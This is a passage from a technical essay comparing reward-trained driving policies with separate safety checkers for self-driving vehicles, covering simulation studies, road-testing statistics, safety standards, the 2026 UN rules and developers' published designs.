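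The SpeedLimit result is therefore weak evidence about hand-designed layers. An ordinary speed limiter, which cuts power as the car approaches 1.5 m/s, would have done much better than any of the five methods.

The same group extended the comparison to six tasks in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (2023). Only one task involved driving in traffic, and its results are so close to the earlier MetaDrive figures that they are probably not independent evidence. In a new version of SpeedLimit that replaced the car with a four-legged robot, the layer did better than the Lagrangian method, with 12.7% unsafe steps against 27.2%. The ranking of the methods depends on the task and probably on how well the researchers tuned each one.

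A test of a new method that combines the two designs is more useful. The policy trains with the fixed penalty described above. At run time, a layer makes up to 20 small corrections to each proposed action to lower the predicted future cost. Zhang and colleagues tested each half of the method separately, with the four-legged robot and a small drone that had to follow a circular path.

| Version | Robot: unsafe steps | Robot: score | Drone: unsafe steps | Drone: score |
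|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 95.3% | 1,382 | 24.2% | 245 |
| Layer only | 38.9% | 989 | 0.62% | 212 |
| Penalty in training only | 5.1% | 1,016 | 0.49% | 242 |
| Both | 0.6% | 966 | 0.09% | 242 |

The corrections start from the policy's proposed action, so they work best when that action is already nearly safe. A robot trained only for speed proposed actions so far over the limit that the layer often couldn't bring them within it. The drone's proposals were closer to safe, and either half alone was enough to prevent most violations. The corrections made each decision take five times as long, but the resulting 2.5 milliseconds is still fast enough for a car that decides ten times a second.

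With this combination, the car was in a collision or off the road in 0.85% of steps, compared with 3.81% for ordinary training, so the driving task was still not safe.

### A verified layer at three German junctions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff tested a safety layer that uses worst-case calculations instead of a learned model. A *braking set* contains the positions and speeds from which the car can still stop safely behind the vehicle ahead. The policy has 63 options, each a combination of lane, direction and acceleration. The layer removes the unsafe ones before the policy chooses.

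It applies two checks to each option:

- The lane check requires a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and, for a lane change, from the vehicles in the new lane.
- The junction check uses reachable sets to find the earliest moment at which another vehicle could reach the place where the two routes cross. From then on, it treats that place as occupied, so the car must either get through before that moment or wait.

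As in the verified-stop procedure, each option must also end in a fallback manoeuvre. Here, the car either brakes to a standstill or accelerates out of the junction and then brakes.

The traffic came from recordings at three junctions in Aachen. In each of about 4,800 scenes, the trained car replaced one recorded vehicle. For scenes not used in training, the table gives the collision rate and then the share of drives that reached the goal. It leaves out collisions that another vehicle caused, for example by hitting the car from behind.

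| Junction | No layer | Lane check only | Junction check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendplatz | 4.1%, 65.9% | 1.9%, 75.8% | 4.5%, 43.3% | 0%, 29.9% |
| Frankenburg | 7.2%, 44.4% | 4.6%, 54.6% | 4.9%, 30.4% | 0%, 25.3% |
| Heckstraße | 1.4%, 75.0% | 2.4%, 71.2% | 2.4%, 51.7% | 0%, 28.8% |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions but reached its goal in less than a third of the drives. The collision count alone is not enough to judge the layer, since a parked car would also cause no collisions. At Bendplatz, the layer prevented about four collisions per 100 drives, but 36 more cars failed to arrive. That may still be a good tradeoff, because a crash is much worse than a failed trip.

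Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low arrival rate mainly to conservative settings. The layer ignores traffic lights and rights of way, so the car has to allow for vehicles that should give way to it. The team left out a fourth, more complex junction because the car mostly stopped there. In Wang's motorway tests, by contrast, more cars reached their goal with a layer than without one. Motorway driving mainly requires keeping a distance from vehicles travelling the same way, whereas crossing a junction requires knowing which vehicles will yield.

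The lane check alone improved both safety and progress at two of the junctions. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that the policy learned better because it had fewer and safer options. At Heckstraße, both results were worse than without a safety layer. However, the test there had only about 290 scenes, with roughly seven collisions with the check and four without, so the difference in collisions could be due to chance. The junction check alone lowered the arrival rate everywhere and reduced collisions only at Frankenburg.

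### Drivers who suddenly change lanes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) used a safety layer for motorway driving in CARLA, at speeds of up to 36 km/h. The layer checks the distances to the vehicles ahead and behind, in the car's own lane and the next one. The policy chooses to speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. If the layer rejects that choice, a second network, trained without the rejected option, makes another. If the layer rejects that too, a third network chooses between the last two options. The replacement is therefore usually a learned decision instead of a fixed one.

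In Yan and colleagues' method, the car receives a reward for speed only while it keeps its safe distances. In ordinary traffic on a three-lane road, the car had no collisions. In a harder version, a close vehicle in the next lane could suddenly cut into the car's lane, with a probability of 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers and 1 in 27 for cautious ones. The collision rate rose to 13.4%, and the average speed fell from 7.3 to 6.7 m/s. Yan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their method is collision-free in both training and use.

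They also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on a two-lane road with sudden lane changes.

| Version | Collisions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 7.1% | 155 |
| Without the special reward | 12.9% | 70 |
| Without the layer | 61.2% | 26 |
| Without the mapping rules | 62.3% | −83 |

The layer made a large difference here, even though the policy without it was trained on a reward that used the same safe distances. But the layer helped little without the *mapping rules*, which adapt the distance checks to different road layouts. These rules count a vehicle near the lane boundary as being in both lanes. That probably matters when a vehicle cuts in, because a layer that still places it in the next lane will react late. The rules also do several other things, so the test can't show which part was responsible.

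The remaining collisions have at least two likely causes. A vehicle that cuts in from a few metres away can break the safe distance before the car can respond. The layer also has no verified fallback manoeuvre. If the car is too close to the vehicles both ahead and behind and can't change lanes safely, the layer lets the car only hold its speed, whereas RSS would require it to brake for the vehicle ahead.

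### What training alone has achieved

The best evidence for leaving safety to training is still the self-play experiment by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple. They trained their policy on eight maps with a total of 136 km of road, which the Gigaflow simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored. Each simulated world had up to 150 road users, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, and the same neural network controlled them all.

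The reward had much the same terms as in the Tartu experiment, plus a penalty for running stop signs. Each road user had randomly chosen weights for these terms, so some drove cautiously, others often ran red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. No road user could observe the others' weights or destinations. The policy therefore had to learn to cope with reckless drivers, which a policy trained only in orderly traffic would not have to do.

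This experiment stands out for its scale. Training covered 1.6 billion km and took less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million kilometres, the full run would cost less than $8,000. The training also discarded up to 80% of the recorded steps because their outcomes were close to what the value function had predicted. Most of these steps came from uneventful driving, so the policy learned mainly from outcomes that the value function had predicted poorly. This partly answers the 2016 objection that rare accidents get lost among ordinary drives.

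Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training and reviewed its failures:

- In Waymax, the car had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, or 0.42%. They judged that 55.6% were unavoidable because of how other simulated vehicles behaved, and that 41.7% occurred because the scene began with the car already touching something. In the remaining five scenes, they considered the policy at fault.
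- In nuPlan, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor errors, four to pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two to other vehicles running red lights.
- In CARLA, they attributed 33% of all infractions to gridlock caused by the simulator's traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks for red lights and stop signs.

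An independent reviewer might assign some of the blame differently. A careful driver sometimes slows down before anyone steps into the road, as Koopman argued about the child in Santa Monica.

In the self-play test, the policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, but the Waymax results suggest a much higher rate in other traffic. Each Waymax scene covers less than 100 metres, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. The policy had five avoidable collisions in that distance, or at least one every 880 km. Difficult moments are probably more frequent per kilometre in these scenes than in an ordinary drive, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that perception errors or erratic vehicles had contributed to the five collisions. Even so, the self-play figure comes from driving among copies of the same policy, so it can't be used to predict the crash rate among people.

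For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

Other researchers, including the Tartu team, haven't matched Gigaflow's results. Cornelisse and colleagues found that policies trained by self-play without human data had far fewer at-fault collisions when they trained on more maps, up to about 10,000. In tests among rule-based vehicles, the policies had such collisions in 42.8% of scenes after training on 10 maps, 5.8% after 1,000, 3.2% after 10,000 and 3.8% after 50,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training on 100 maps reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%.

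### How far the results can be compared

The table shows the main results. Because the studies count failures differently, results are better compared within a row than between rows.

| Task | Other traffic | Without a layer | With a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and spaceship (Dalal and colleagues) | None, only fixed walls | Frequent violations with every penalty zone | No violations; faster learning |
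| Route in MetaDrive (Zhang and colleagues) | Dense simulated traffic | 9.2 unsafe steps per drive; 74% arrived (Lagrangian) | 12.9 unsafe steps per drive; 73% arrived |
| Aachen junctions (Krasowski and colleagues) | Recorded vehicles; no pedestrians or cyclists | 1.4% to 7.2% collisions; 44% to 75% arrived | No collisions caused by the car; 25% to 30% arrived |
| Two-lane motorway (Yan and colleagues) | Simulated vehicles that may cut in | 61.2% collisions; average score 26 | 7.1% collisions; average score 155 |
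| Waymax (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | Rule-based vehicles on recorded routes | 0.42% collisions, about 0.01% judged at fault | Not tested |

Many of the policies without a safety layer drove poorly. In Yan and colleagues' tests in ordinary two-lane traffic, a policy trained on a simple mix of speed and collision penalties crashed in 91.4% of drives, while one trained with the Lagrangian method crashed in 3.1%. In the Aachen study, the reward for arriving and the penalty for a collision were both 50 points, so one arrival offset one collision. That policy was trained for 500,000 steps, compared with more than a trillion for Gigaflow's.

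A safety layer has much more to correct when the driving policy is bad than when it is good. If the review of the Waymax collisions is right, a layer on the Gigaflow policy could have prevented only five crashes, and it might have braked unnecessarily in about 44,000 other scenes. None of these experiments measured whether the benefit of preventing those crashes would exceed the harm from unnecessary braking.

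Nearly all the tests also gave the car better information than it would have on a road. Yan and colleagues read the positions and speeds of other vehicles directly from the simulator. The Aachen study assumed exact measurements and an unobstructed view. Gigaflow added noise and hid some road users, but its policy still received positions and speeds instead of camera images. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), all earlier self-play results in driving also relied on such inputs. Its own method trains from simulated camera images, but it imitates an expert instead of using reinforcement learning.

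The simulated traffic often suits the design under test. Krasowski and colleagues left out scenes that began in an unsafe state and scenes in which a vehicle appeared close to the car shortly after the start. These exclusions are reasonable when testing a proof, but a real car can't always avoid such situations. In Yan and colleagues' motorway test, the collision rate rose from zero to 13.4% when other drivers stopped behaving as the safety layer assumes. Self-play has a similar weakness because its policies may not coordinate safely with people, as *SPACeR* (2025) warns.

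Most of the tests were too short to measure crash rates near those of human drivers. If a car has no crashes in n independent drives, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n per drive, at 95% confidence. The Aachen tests had no collisions in about 1,450 scenes, which is compatible with a true rate of one collision in every 480 scenes. Yan and colleagues' 1,000 collision-free drives lasted at most 40 seconds each. At the average speed, they covered at most about 290 km in total, which is compatible with a collision about every 100 km.

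To show that a car crashes less often than once in 800,000 km, a developer would need about 2.4 million km without a crash. Gigaflow's vehicles together cover that distance in about 20 minutes, but the result would apply only to the traffic in the simulator.

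## Which design is easier to show to be safe?

A car can be safer than a human driver without anyone being able to prove it, because the worst accidents are too rare to measure quickly. A safety layer can make the proof easier, since engineers can test a small checker far more thoroughly than a large neural network. The advantage is large, but most of it disappears if the policy and the layer fail for related reasons. The main standards and the new UN rules don't require a separate layer, but developers have to justify whichever design they choose.

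### What road testing can prove

The 3/n limit used earlier for crash-free drives in a simulator also applies to miles on the road. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). This is e^(−3), or about 5%, at λ = 3/n and lower at higher rates, so n miles without a fatal crash rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence.

American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse, a developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take six years. If one fatal crash happens along the way, the upper limit on the crash rate after n miles rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs about 470 million miles in total.

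Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail this test:

| True fatal crash rate | Expected fatal crashes in 300 million miles | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3 | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 1.5 | 22% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 0.3 | 74% |

Measuring safety by minor crashes takes less driving. For police-reported crashes, the 2.4 million km (1.5 million miles) calculated earlier would be enough. But a learned driver could have far fewer minor crashes than people do and just as many fatal ones, so the result for one kind of crash can't be applied to the other.

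Near misses are even more frequent. A European Commission study from October 2026, as summarized by the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, tested several measures of crash risk on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by following distance, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83.2%. Such measures can show that a fleet's driving is getting worse, but they don't give the number of deaths to expect from a given number of near misses.

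### Why retraining weakens the evidence

The 300 million miles also have to come from the same policy. Developers retrain their networks regularly, and retraining adjusts weights that the network uses in many situations. An update meant to improve merging could change how the car passes cyclists. Engineers can often trace which functions a change affects in conventional software, but this is much harder in a neural network.

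If the fleet of 1,000 cars switches to a new policy every month, each version drives about 4.2 million miles. If a version has no fatal crashes over that distance, we can conclude only that its fatal crash rate is below one per 1.4 million miles, which is about 70 times the human rate.

Miles driven with the old policy still provide some evidence about the updated one. The developer can run recorded situations through both versions and examine every case where they choose differently. If the comparison shows that the update at most doubles the fatal crash rate, then 300 million miles without a fatal crash under the old policy imply at most two per 100 million miles under the new one. But recordings contain few of the rare situations that lead to fatal crashes, so the comparison is least reliable for those situations.

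### The doer and the checker

A safety layer reduces how much the developer has to prove about the policy. In this arrangement, which engineers call *doer and checker*, the policy is the doer and can be as large and complicated as good driving requires. Most of the safety claim depends on the checker, which is small. Like the guard in Simplex, the checker only has to detect dangerous plans, and it may reject a good plan when it is unclear whether the plan is safe.

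*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes open-source driving software as a set of complex, interdependent tasks that rely heavily on neural networks. It is hard to prove anything about one part of such a system without considering the rest. The RSS following distance, by contrast, takes a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers can prove the formula correct and test every path through the code. The Autonomous (2021), an industry initiative, lists collisions, instability, leaving the lane and speeding as examples of what a checker could test for.

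Engineers can also give the checker dangerous plans directly, without waiting for the policy to produce them. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous plan once per 100,000 miles and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the car takes one unsafe action per 100 million miles. Road tests of the whole car would need 300 million clean miles to confirm that figure. Testing the parts separately takes much less:

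- If the policy drives 300,000 miles without proposing a dangerous plan, its rate is below one per 100,000 miles.
- If the checker catches 3,000 varied dangerous plans without a miss, its miss rate is below one in 1,000.

Each result holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. After updating the policy, the developer can leave the checker unchanged and repeat only the first test, which the fleet of 1,000 cars could finish in just over two days. But the new policy may make different kinds of mistakes, and the checker's miss rate on the old ones may not apply to them. A checker with a worst-case proof doesn't have this problem as long as its assumptions hold.

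### How ISO 26262 divides a requirement

ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, allows this kind of argument. It assigns each hazard a level from A to D, based on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. Level D requires the strictest development and testing. The rating below A is QM (quality management), which means ordinary good practice.

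The standard lets engineers divide a D requirement between two parts of a system in three ways: D and QM, C and A, or B and B. The doer and checker argument is based on the first. For a requirement such as "never pull out in front of an oncoming vehicle", the checker would have to meet level D and the policy only QM.

A requirement can be divided between two parts only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show that a failure in one part can't spread to the other and that no single cause is likely to disable both.

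These conditions also apply to whatever the checker depends on. If the checker uses the policy's list of detected objects, the perception network that produces the list must also meet level D, so the part that has to meet that level is no longer small. One solution is to give the checker its own simpler sensors. Another is for the policy to supply evidence with each proposed action, such as the laser measurements that show a clear lane. The checker then has to confirm that the measurements are genuine and cover the whole lane, which is easier than recognizing every object in it.

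ISO 26262 also covers only part of the problem. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard was written for conventional cars with human drivers, to cover systems such as airbags and stability control. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, so it does not cover a network that runs as built but misjudges a gap.

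### When both parts fail together

The figure of one unsafe action per 100 million miles depends on independence. Suppose that a share s of the policy's dangerous plans have a cause that also blinds the checker. Thick fog might hide an oncoming car from both, for example. The rate of unsafe actions is then

rate = d × [s + (1 − s) × m]

where d is the rate of dangerous plans and m is the checker's miss rate for the remaining plans. With d at one per 100,000 miles and m at one in 1,000, the results are:

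| Share of dangerous plans with a shared cause | Average distance between unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million miles |
| 0.1% | 50 million miles |
| 1% | 9 million miles |
| 10% | 1 million miles |

If a tenth of the dangerous plans have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, unsafe actions are about 100 times as frequent as the independent calculation predicts. Improving the checker's miss rate on the other plans hardly helps, because catching all of them would still leave one unsafe action per million miles. The layer still makes the car ten times safer, but a developer who assumed independence would claim a thousandfold improvement.

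Independence is also hard to measure. To show that fewer than 0.1% of dangerous plans share a cause with a failure of the safety layer, the developer would have to examine about 3,000 dangerous plans and find no such case. The policy would have to produce these plans on the road, because plans that engineers write for a test lack the fog or the faulty map that caused the real ones. If the policy produces one dangerous plan per 100,000 miles, collecting 3,000 takes 300 million miles, the same distance needed to test the whole car.

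Developers have to argue mainly from the design that the driving policy and the checker fail independently. They can give the checker separate sensors, a separate computer and its own power supply, and avoid training both parts on the same data. They can also create shared problems, such as a dirty camera or an outdated map, and see whether both parts fail. Heavy rain can still degrade two different sensors at once, and the tests cover only the causes that somebody has thought of.

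The calculation also leaves out dangers that the checker creates. If the checker brakes hard needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 10,000 of these stops is dangerous, these stops alone add one unsafe action per 100 million miles.

### What the standards require

Several standards deal with what ISO 26262 leaves out. None of those in this table makes a separate safety layer compulsory.

| Standard | Published | What it covers |
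|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor is dazzled or a network misjudges a scene. The developer must look for such situations and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. |
| UL 4600 | 2020, revised 2022 and 2023 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle, including what it must address |
| IEEE 2846 | 2022 | The assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead can brake. It doesn't set the values. |
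| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Safety of AI components in road vehicles, including training data, testing, monitoring in use and the argument that they are safe enough |

A more recent document, ISO/TS 5083, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems as a whole. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists it as current.

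IEEE 2846 is most directly useful to a developer with a rule-based layer, because the safety proof for such a layer depends on the assumptions the standard covers. The developer still has to choose and defend the braking figures.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how the standards combine in a safety case. Safety means the absence of unreasonable risk, and ISO 26262 defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in the circumstances by society's moral standards. The developer turns this into an *acceptance criterion*, such as causing serious injuries no more often per mile than human drivers do. A *validation target* is the measured value the developer uses to argue that the car meets the criterion.

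A developer can make a safety case for either design. For the reward-only design, the case rests mostly on statistics from simulation and road tests, which have the limits described above. With a separate safety layer, the developer can add a proof about the checker, but must also defend the proof's assumptions and the claim that the checker is independent of the learned policy.

A safety case is weakened by its author wanting it to succeed. Favarò and colleagues, who wrote their paper for the robotaxi company Waymo, acknowledge that safety cases tend towards confirmation bias and present publishing the method as one way to counter it. Their paper describes how Waymo builds its argument but doesn't include the safety case itself, so outsiders can judge the method but not the evidence.

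### The UN rules of 2026

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulations come in two parallel texts because countries follow two different treaties.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, but it doesn't take effect automatically in each country. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member should either begin the process of adding some or all of the regulation to national law or give written notice of why it can't.

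UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. Members have six months to object to the regulation, under a treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It will enter into force at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

The draft global regulation's requirements include a valid safety case, a company-wide system for managing safety, credible testing, and monitoring after the cars are on the road, according to NHTSA's summary. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the required standard as at least that of a competent and careful human driver. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass-fail tests, according to the session record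 reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN rules on automated driving are technology-neutral and performance-based, according to a law firm's analysis, *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026), so they don't prescribe a design. They do require a fallback. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, says that a car that needs a person to take over must bring itself to a safe, controlled state if nobody responds. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, similarly requires a manoeuvre that minimizes risk. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because these requirements concern what the car does, a single network that had learned to pull over safely might meet them, if its developer could show that it did so reliably.

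Regulators take a similar approach. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles set performance requirements and tests, and they also require the manufacturer to demonstrate in documents that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until July 2027.

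The UN rules may eventually treat learned drivers differently. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, Japan is concerned that investigators can't see how such a model reached a decision, reproduce its behaviour reliably or trace the cause of an accident. Japan suggests identifying the problems, then discussing whether these systems need their own requirements, before amending the rules. A separate safety layer could help with some of this, because a record of its checks would show which of the model's proposals it had accepted and why, but the summary doesn't mention one.

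The Netherlands proposed the same month that regulators instead oversee how a company manages its data, training, testing and model changes. This would avoid special tests for AI products and a new approval for every model update. It would also make regulators depend more on the developer's own evidence that a retrained policy is still safe.

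## What do developers of self-driving vehicles do?

Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, General Motors (GM), Torc and Nvidia all describe a check on what the learned driver proposes. Waymo and GM also describe rewards and penalties in training, so they combine the two designs. The checks range from a few fixed rules inside the planner to a complete second driving system. Waymo's checker is partly learned. Nearly everything known about these designs comes from the companies' own accounts, which give little detail and promote a product.

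### What training rewards

Waymo's driving policy is trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties for its actions, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025). A second trained model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says the Critic checks for unsafe driving, breaches of traffic law, clumsy turns and uncomfortable braking. The reward therefore seems to come at least partly from a neural network instead of a formula with a few weights. Waymo doesn't publish how much progress would offset a crash in this reward, so nobody outside the company can repeat Knox and colleagues' break-even calculation for it.

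The Critic also reviews recordings from the road. When it flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative, trains the policy on it and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic evaluates it again. Waymo argues that without a good Critic the policy would risk "grading its own homework". But the policy, the simulator and the Critic are all adapted from one large model, so a gap in what that model learned could affect both the policy and the Critic.

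GM's method is closer to the weighted sums described earlier. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026), GM's director of onboard autonomy, writes that training can reward progress and safety and penalize collisions and boundary violations. He doesn't give the weights.

Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, learns the reward from people. As Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains, its software proposes many possible manoeuvres several times a second, scores each one and follows the best. The scores come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which looks for the reward function that makes recorded expert driving most probable. In the standard version of this method, the probability that an expert chooses proposal i is

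P(i) = e^(Rᵢ) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂) + … )

where Rᵢ is the reward of proposal i. Suppose that expert drivers behind a slow vehicle stay in lane 90% of the time and change lanes 10% of the time. Staying in lane must then score ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, more than changing lanes. No engineer has to guess that figure.

This avoids setting the weights by trial and error, but it can copy bad habits. *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024) gives the example of drivers who commonly roll through stop signs. Recordings also contain few emergencies, and Bagnell points out that even experts can make mistakes in situations they have never faced. Aurora covers some of these cases with human judgements of simulated drives and others with fixed rules.

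### What the car checks before it acts

Aurora calls its fixed rules *invariants*. The lorry must stop at red lights, must not leave the roadway and must not avoid one collision by causing another. Some rules cover very rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway. Aurora applies these rules while ranking the proposals, so the lorry can take the best manoeuvre that obeys them. This resembles the 2016 planner of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues more than a layer that vetoes one finished plan. Bagnell doesn't explain what happens if every proposal breaks a rule. Both posts are from 2024, and Aurora may have changed the design since.

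GM's guardrails act on planned trajectories and cover physical limits, the drivable area and safety margins. Agarwal argues that putting such guardrails around a single large network makes it safer but doesn't make its decisions easier to explain or test. GM therefore also has the network output a readable list of objects and a map. Torc, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck, similarly trains separate perception, prediction and planning modules together and adds "deterministic, rule-based guardrails", but it doesn't list the rules. It wants predictable checks because lorries take longer to stop than cars and are less able to swerve.

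Of the developers' checkers, Waymo's least resembles the small, provable checker in the doer and checker argument. The company's August 2026 post describes a separate, AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The system uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo calls it a "hard backstop" and considers it essential for a driverless service.

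A learned checker may recognize dangers that are hard to express as rules. For example, it is harder to write a rule for whose turn it is at a crowded four-way stop than one for maximum braking. However, engineers can't easily prove that a learned checker is correct, so they have to rely on a measured miss rate, which Waymo doesn't give in either post.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a narrower check in its safety case framework, published in August 2026. A collision checker examines whether the main system's planned trajectory is safe and intervenes if it is not. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a Zoox patent application, covers a secondary system that validates the primary one and can control the vehicle to avoid a collision. The application shows that Zoox's engineers had considered such a design by 2022, but not that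 its cars use this version.

Nvidia, which supplies computers and software to carmakers, pairs the learned driver with a complete second system. A diagram in its product brief (Nvidia, 2025) shows an end-to-end model and a conventional stack with its own perception, prediction and planning. The car follows the end-to-end model's plan if the system validates it, and otherwise follows a fallback plan. This resembles the Boeing 777's two controllers. The brief doesn't mention the Safety Force Field, Nvidia's 2019 method for such checks.

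### Whether the checker sees for itself

A checker that shares the policy's perception also shares its blind spots. The table compares the companies' accounts on this point.

| Developer | What training rewards | What the car checks | Does the check have its own perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Driving that the Critic rates well | Every planned trajectory, against physical limits and traffic law | Not stated |
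| Zoox | Not stated | The planned trajectory, for collisions | Yes |
| Aurora | Driving like that of experts | Proposed manoeuvres, against fixed rules | Not described; the rules use the system's internal predictions |
| GM | Progress and safety, with penalties for collisions and boundary violations | Planned trajectories, against physical limits, drivable area and margins | It can use the driving model's perception |
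| Torc | Not stated | Rule-based guardrails | Not stated |
| Nvidia | Not stated | The end-to-end model's plan | Yes, in the conventional stack |

Zoox makes the clearest claim to independence, saying that its checker uses "its own perception and algorithms". Zoox doesn't say whether the checker also has its own sensors. If it shares the main system's cameras, a dirty lens could still affect both. Nvidia's conventional stack has the same problem, since both systems appear to use the same sensor data in the diagram.

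Waymo's safety layer probably shares some information with the policy. According to the December 2025 post, the driving model outputs trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and its list of objects helps with safety checks on the road. The layer may also have other inputs. Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar, so one blinded sensor wouldn't hide everything. But feeding three kinds of sensor into one model doesn't provide the independent check of a safety layer that detects objects separately from the policy.

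GM's Agarwal writes that the trajectory generator and the guardrails can both use the same detected objects and map. Sharing them makes the system cheaper to build and easier to debug, but the guardrails can be expected to catch a bad plan only when the perception is correct.

### Developers that rely more on one trained network

Tesla and Wayve are among the best-known companies that call their driving software end-to-end, meaning that one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving decisions. Even companies that add checks accept much of the argument for this approach. Nvidia explains that separate modules lose information each time one passes results to the next. Agarwal grants that a single network can learn from large amounts of unlabelled driving data and adapts to new places better than a chain of modules. Waymo has also moved to fewer, larger models because its many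 specialized ones became unmanageable.

Torc objects that engineers often can't tell why such a network made a mistake, and that retraining it to fix one situation can make it worse in another. Urmson predicts that developers of pure end-to-end systems will end up adding improvised rules to the output, and that what is sold as end-to-end "isn't, or won't be" end-to-end in practice. Torc and Urmson's company both sell a competing design, and neither supports its criticism with test results. The self-play experiments described earlier suggest that a single policy can learn to drive well in simulation, although they didn't test it with real sensors.

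Waymo, GM and Torc all use end-to-end training, in which the correction for a bad trajectory passes back through the perception part of the network, but all three also check the trajectories the network produces. Another company that calls its driving software end-to-end may also run a check, and the lack of any mention in its public statements is not evidence that the car lacks one.

Mobileye instead published rules for the safety check (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety) without specifying the driving policy. Nuro's learned risk limit falls between these approaches. Developers differ mainly in how much of the check they write by hand and how much the check shares with the policy.

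### Zoox's safety case

Zoox estimates how many miles its fleet will drive per collision, per injury and per death, combining the risks from driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations. Before each safety-relevant update, it recalculates these estimates and compares them with a target based on human crash data for similar roads. Zoox also searches in simulation for situations in which its car would crash, then weights the results by how often the fleet meets such situations. The weighted result depends on getting those frequencies right, as does the reweighting of rare accidents in training.

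Zoox accepts that an average can hide very rare dangers, so it also requires its robotaxi to do at least as well as a normal human driver in a separate set of emergency scenarios, many involving pedestrians and cyclists. However, The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox describes its target only as "significantly safer" than human drivers and does not publish the rate its fleet has reached.

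Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* quotes Zoox vice president Qi Hommes as saying that 3 million miles of real driving give the company high confidence in its predictions. That confidence may be reasonable for minor collisions. For deaths, 3 million miles without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above one per million miles, nearly 100 times the human rate. Any claim of a lower death rate depends on the simulations. Axios adds that the framework is the company's own method and not an independent certification.

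### Do Zoox's recalls show whether its checker works?

Zoox has filed five software recalls since March 2025. In each, the cars did something a safety layer might have prevented or caused, but none of the available recall documents mentions the collision checker.

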